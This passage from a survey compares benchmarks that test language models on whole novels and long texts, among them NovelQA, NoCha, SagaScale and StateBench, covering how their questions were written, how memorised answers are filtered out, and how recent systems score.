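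*NovelQA* applies the idea to whole novels. The question writers were mostly university students of English, who chose novels they already knew. They wrote half of the questions freely and half from templates, and supported each answer with passages from the novel or with their reasoning. Three of the researchers checked the results, removed anything subjective, and kept 79.4%, leaving 2,305 questions on 89 novels. A system answers either in its own words or by choosing from four options.

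The marked evidence helps with the third premise, because a checker can compare an answer with the novel instead of a summary. The researchers also used it to test whether models could quote the evidence for their answers. GPT-4 scored 31.7 out of 100 and Claude 2.1 scored 25.0, although both answered about 46% of the questions correctly in their own words. The scores may be low partly because the models didn't follow the instructions after such a long input.

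NovelQA also has a proper human score. People who had read five of the novels, but had not written the questions about them, answered 100 questions. They got 90% right when answering in their own words and 97% when choosing from four options. The latest score for a system answering in its own words, from November 2026, is 72.1%. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for GLM-5.3, an open model from the company Z.ai. The answers were judged by a different model from the one NovelQA's makers used, so the 18-point gap between the system and the human readers is approximate.

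### Synthesis or extraction?

NovelQA classifies 35% of its questions as "multi-hop", meaning that the evidence is in several places. Nobody has established such a figure for NarrativeQA. Of NovelQA's 807 multi-hop questions, 463 belong to a category called "times". *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) quotes one about how many times a character called Bran jumped off and ran. GPT-4 got 21% of the "times" questions right, but just under half of the other multi-hop questions. Its low overall score on multi-hop questions, 33%, is therefore largely a result of this category. Counting does require evidence from all over a book, but a reader can understand a novel very well without counting anything.

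Bonomo and colleagues argue that LiteraryQA, whose questions come from summaries, requires a system to combine information from several passages and understand the narrative broadly, while NovelQA tests whether a system can extract details precisely. They conclude that the two tests complement each other and that LiteraryQA is better suited to measuring synthesis.

Bonomo and colleagues are right that NovelQA has many questions about minor details, which form their own category and make up 22% of the total. A summary-based test would contain few of these. However, their table comparing the tests misleadingly lists "paragraphs" as the source of NovelQA's questions. The question writers had read the whole novel and attached passages as evidence for their answers.

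The claim about LiteraryQA has less support. Bonomo and colleagues infer it from how the workers wrote the questions, and they report no experiment on how many passages an answer needs. A sentence in a summary can describe a single scene, as with the bayonet wound in *Jacob's Ladder*. LiteraryQA's questions are more often about important events, but answering them does not necessarily take more synthesis.

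### True and false claims about new novels

Karpinska and colleagues designed NoCha to make it hard for a model to be right for the wrong reason. They recruited 23 people who had read novels published in 2023 or 2024. For each pair of claims, a reader wrote a true claim and a false claim about the same event or character, with an explanation. NoCha has 1,001 pairs on 67 books, four of which are classics. About 30% of the pairs include a claim that a language model wrote. A model is given the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly.

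Recent novels protect the fourth premise, because a model trained before a book came out cannot remember it. The researchers also checked the second premise directly. They had readers judge how much of the book was necessary for 121 of the pairs:

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% |
| The whole book | 47.9% |

Over half of the pairs therefore require only one passage from the book, even though the writers knew the whole book. Models averaged 59.8% on pairs that required a sentence or two and 41.6% on pairs that required the whole book.

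The researchers also gave GPT-4o selected excerpts of about 285 words in place of the book. On a shared set of about 350 pairs, it got 28.9% right with 5 excerpts, 46.5% with 25, 51.0% with 50 and 58.2% with the full text. Random guessing would give 25%, so five excerpts helped little. Adding more excerpts helped far more than adding passages had helped systems on NarrativeQA. A keyword search chose the excerpts, so part of the gain may come from a better chance of including the right one.

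GPT-4o had the best overall score in 2024, with 55.8%, but this result is old and doesn't show how current models would do. The researchers give 97.4% for people, which isn't directly comparable because it counts separate claims (148 of 152 labelled correctly), while GPT-4o had to get both claims in a pair right. If the 152 claims made up 76 pairs and the four mistakes were in different pairs, people would have scored 94.7% by the stricter rule.

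### One pair and one question

The example on NoCha's website comes from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. A character called Nusis, who is an Apoth, a profession the author invented, examines a "reagents key" from a wooden chest. In the true claim, Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal the key opens, despite her skills. In the false claim, she uses her skills and succeeds. She cannot identify the portal because the object is actually a cure for a kind of poisoning.

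One of the NarrativeQA examples that Bonomo and colleagues print is a question about why a landowner, Indefer Jones, originally left his estate to his nephew when he wanted to leave it to his niece. Both reference answers are "Because that was tradition".

A system that guesses at random on each claim about Nusis gets both right a quarter of the time. A system that calls every claim true never gets a pair right, which is how several models in the NoCha study scored below chance. Guessing what is plausible also fails, since one would normally expect an expert to succeed. With Indefer Jones, by contrast, a system that has read nothing could guess from the words "nephew" and "niece" that he felt obliged to choose a man.

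Neither example is certain to need the whole book. If there is a scene in which Nusis admits defeat, it is enough to label both claims, and a system could get full credit without learning that the key is a cure. Karpinska and colleagues found that models often gave wrong explanations even when they labelled a claim correctly. For Indefer Jones, one passage about his belief in male heirs would be enough.

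A computer can mark the NoCha pair unambiguously. For the other question, ROUGE-L scores the wrong answer "Because she was too young" at 2 × 2 / (5 + 4) = 0.44, because it shares "because" and "was" with the reference. The right answer, "He wanted a male heir", gets 0. A model judge should do better, but may also make mistakes.

Free answers have one clear advantage over true-or-false claims. To answer "Why can't Nusis tell what the key opens?", a system would have to come up with the cure itself, whereas a true-or-false claim only requires it to recognize that she failed.

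### Removing what models already know

NoCha avoids famous books, but *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps them and removes the questions that models can answer from memory. It has 77 English and 26 Chinese novels. Its design is close to NarrativeQA's, with a language model in place of the workers. The model received part of a novel's Wikipedia page, usually material such as the synopsis, and related passages from the book, then wrote questions with short answers. Another model checked the answers on the web.

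Du and colleagues then asked four strong models of 2025 every question without the book, and deleted any question that at least one of them got right. This step removed the most questions in a procedure that cut the total from 11,584 to 1,124. In a later test without the books, no model got more than 11.7% of the remaining questions right. Models may also be able to answer some NarrativeQA questions without the text, since its workers started from Wikipedia summaries too, although its books and films are not all as well known.

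The filter removes questions that can be answered by guessing or from memory, so it protects the fourth premise. But it also removes questions about the best-known events, which may be the most important in the story. The filtering needs to be repeated with newer models, which may have memorized more than those four. The researchers checked 100 of the final questions by hand and found 95 fully correct.

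SagaScale also compares how the same models score with a whole novel and with parts of it, a comparison missing for NarrativeQA. On novels that fitted into their context windows, models scored an average of 10.9 points higher with the full text than with three retrieved passages of 512 tokens. The advantage was 4.4 points over a system that could search up to eight times, so repeated searching provided most of the benefit of having the whole book.

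### Tracking changes without a story

*StateBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced on 3 November 2026, tests one ability that stories require, keeping track of facts as they change. Ai2 gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary the knife just before a murder, so the reader has to update who has it. The test uses lists of variables generated by a program, not novels. Each list comes with up to 64,000 changes to the variables' values, and a system has to give the final values or choose them from five options.

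*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes four levels of difficulty, which all have rough equivalents in a story:

- A variable keeps its first value, like a character's place of birth.
- A new value replaces the old one, as when the knife changes hands. Only the last change matters.
- A new value depends on the old one, like the money in a purse after several purchases.
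- Two variables exchange values, as when two people swap coats.

At the two harder levels, missing a single change can make the final answer wrong, so a system can't rely on finding one passage. It can't rely on memorized answers either, because the program can always produce new lists. The reference answers contain no errors because a computer calculates them. StateBench therefore meets three of the premises, but it does not meet the first at all, since there is no story to ask about.

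Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well at the two easier levels. At the harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance once the lists reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An average NarrativeQA story is near the top of that range but contains far fewer changes that a reader must follow exactly. Smaller open models also did much better when a list was worded one way than when the same list was written as changes to spreadsheet cells, so it would be risky to predict from StateBench how well a model follows a novel.

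Hicke and colleagues point out that reading is subjective, which makes it hard to agree on answers, so they study the summaries that models write instead. This avoids faulty reference answers but gives up a simple count of right and wrong answers.

### Open and withheld data

NovelQA withholds the answers and evidence, and does not distribute the 24 copyrighted novels. Karpinska and colleagues release only the NoCha pairs about classics, partly for copyright reasons and partly to keep the rest out of training data. They promise to add new books and test new models themselves. Without new books the protection weakens, because reviews and summaries of the novels from 2023 and 2024 have had time to appear, and the novels themselves may have entered training data.

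Bonomo and colleagues were able to find NarrativeQA's wrong summaries and faulty answers because everything was public. NovelQA and NoCha may have fewer mistakes, but other researchers cannot easily check their withheld data.

Researchers can also use open data to train a system. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 17,000 questions from LiteraryQA, SagaScale and NovelHopQA, another set of questions about novels. The trained system, called MEMENTO, searches a book and takes notes on what it finds. Its accuracy across four tests was 67.8%, compared with 36.9% for the same model with the same tools but without this training. They kept the training and test books separate, so the system could not have learned the test answers from this training. They did not use the fourth test, NovelQA, for training, yet the score on it rose from 39.8% to 64.9%, so the benefit was not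 limited to the style of the training questions.

The table compares the tests that use whole books or texts of similar length.

| Test | Who wrote the questions, and from what | Answer | Evidence marked | Withheld | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteraryQA | Online workers, from summaries; a model made corrections | Own words | No | Nothing | 76.6% (November 2026) |
| NovelQA | Students, from novels they knew | Own words or four options | Yes | Answers, evidence, copyrighted novels | 72.1% (November 2026) |
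| NoCha | Readers of recent novels, with some claims from models | True or false | Explanations; scope for a sample | All but the classics | 55.8% (2024) |
| SagaScale | A model, from Wikipedia and book passages | Own words | Not by people | Nothing | 91.9% on 37 questions (November 2026) |
| StateBench | A program | Own words or five options | Every change is known | Nothing | Chance level on long, hard lists (November 2026) |

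NarrativeQA still compares well with later tests in several ways. It covers 1,572 books and film scripts, about fifteen times as many works as SagaScale, so a few unusual ones have little effect on a score. It has enough questions to train a system, and anyone can inspect all of them. Systems have to write an answer instead of choosing one. Because the workers who wrote the questions started from a summary, they were less likely to ask about trivial details than people who were looking for questions that models would get wrong.

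### Do the same systems do well on every test?

Zhang and colleagues ran the same systems on four of the tests, so the results are easier to compare than scores from separate studies. A model marked each answer right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of right answers for seven of the systems.

| System | Text | LiteraryQA | NovelHopQA | NovelQA | SagaScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Full book | 76.6 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 75.7 |
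| GLM-5.3 | Searches | 71.2 | 43.4 | 72.1 | 91.9 |
| MEMENTO | Searches | 70.2 | 72.8 | 64.9 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Full book, up to 232,000 tokens | 51.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Book, up to 40,000 tokens | 44.8 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Searches | 35.2 | 29.1 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Searches | 10.0 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 16.2 |

LiteraryQA and NovelQA rank 18 of the 21 pairs of systems in the same order. They would probably disagree more if one mainly measured synthesis and the other extraction, although a generally stronger model could be better at both. The clearest disagreement involves NovelHopQA, where GLM-5.3 with searches scored 29 points lower than MEMENTO, even though the two scored about the same on LiteraryQA.

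Some of these figures are weak evidence. SagaScale's column covers only 37 questions, and GPT-5.5 answered at most 100 questions from each test. GPT-5.5's very low scores with searches probably reflect trouble with the note-taking system rather than with the books, since it never wrote a note. Zhang and colleagues divided the LiteraryQA data themselves instead of using the usual test set, so most of the questions probably come from the parts that Bonomo and colleagues cleaned without checking by hand.

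Scores on artificial tests carry over less well to tests on whole books. Karpinska and colleagues compared NoCha with RULER, a set of artificial tasks that includes finding sentences hidden in long texts. With the standard instructions, five models ranked in the same order on both tests, but their scores differed greatly between the two. GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.2% on RULER and 40.2% on NoCha. Command R scored 76.0% on RULER and 19.6% on NoCha, which is below chance.

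Test conditions can greatly affect how models compare on real novels. On NovelQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led a version of GPT-4 Turbo by 15 points when the models answered in their own words. On NoCha, it scored 41.0%, almost the same as a slightly later version of GPT-4 Turbo. NovelQA cut off any text that did not fit in a model's context window, which hurt GPT-4 Turbo more because its window was smaller. For NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues tested each model only on books that fit completely in its window.
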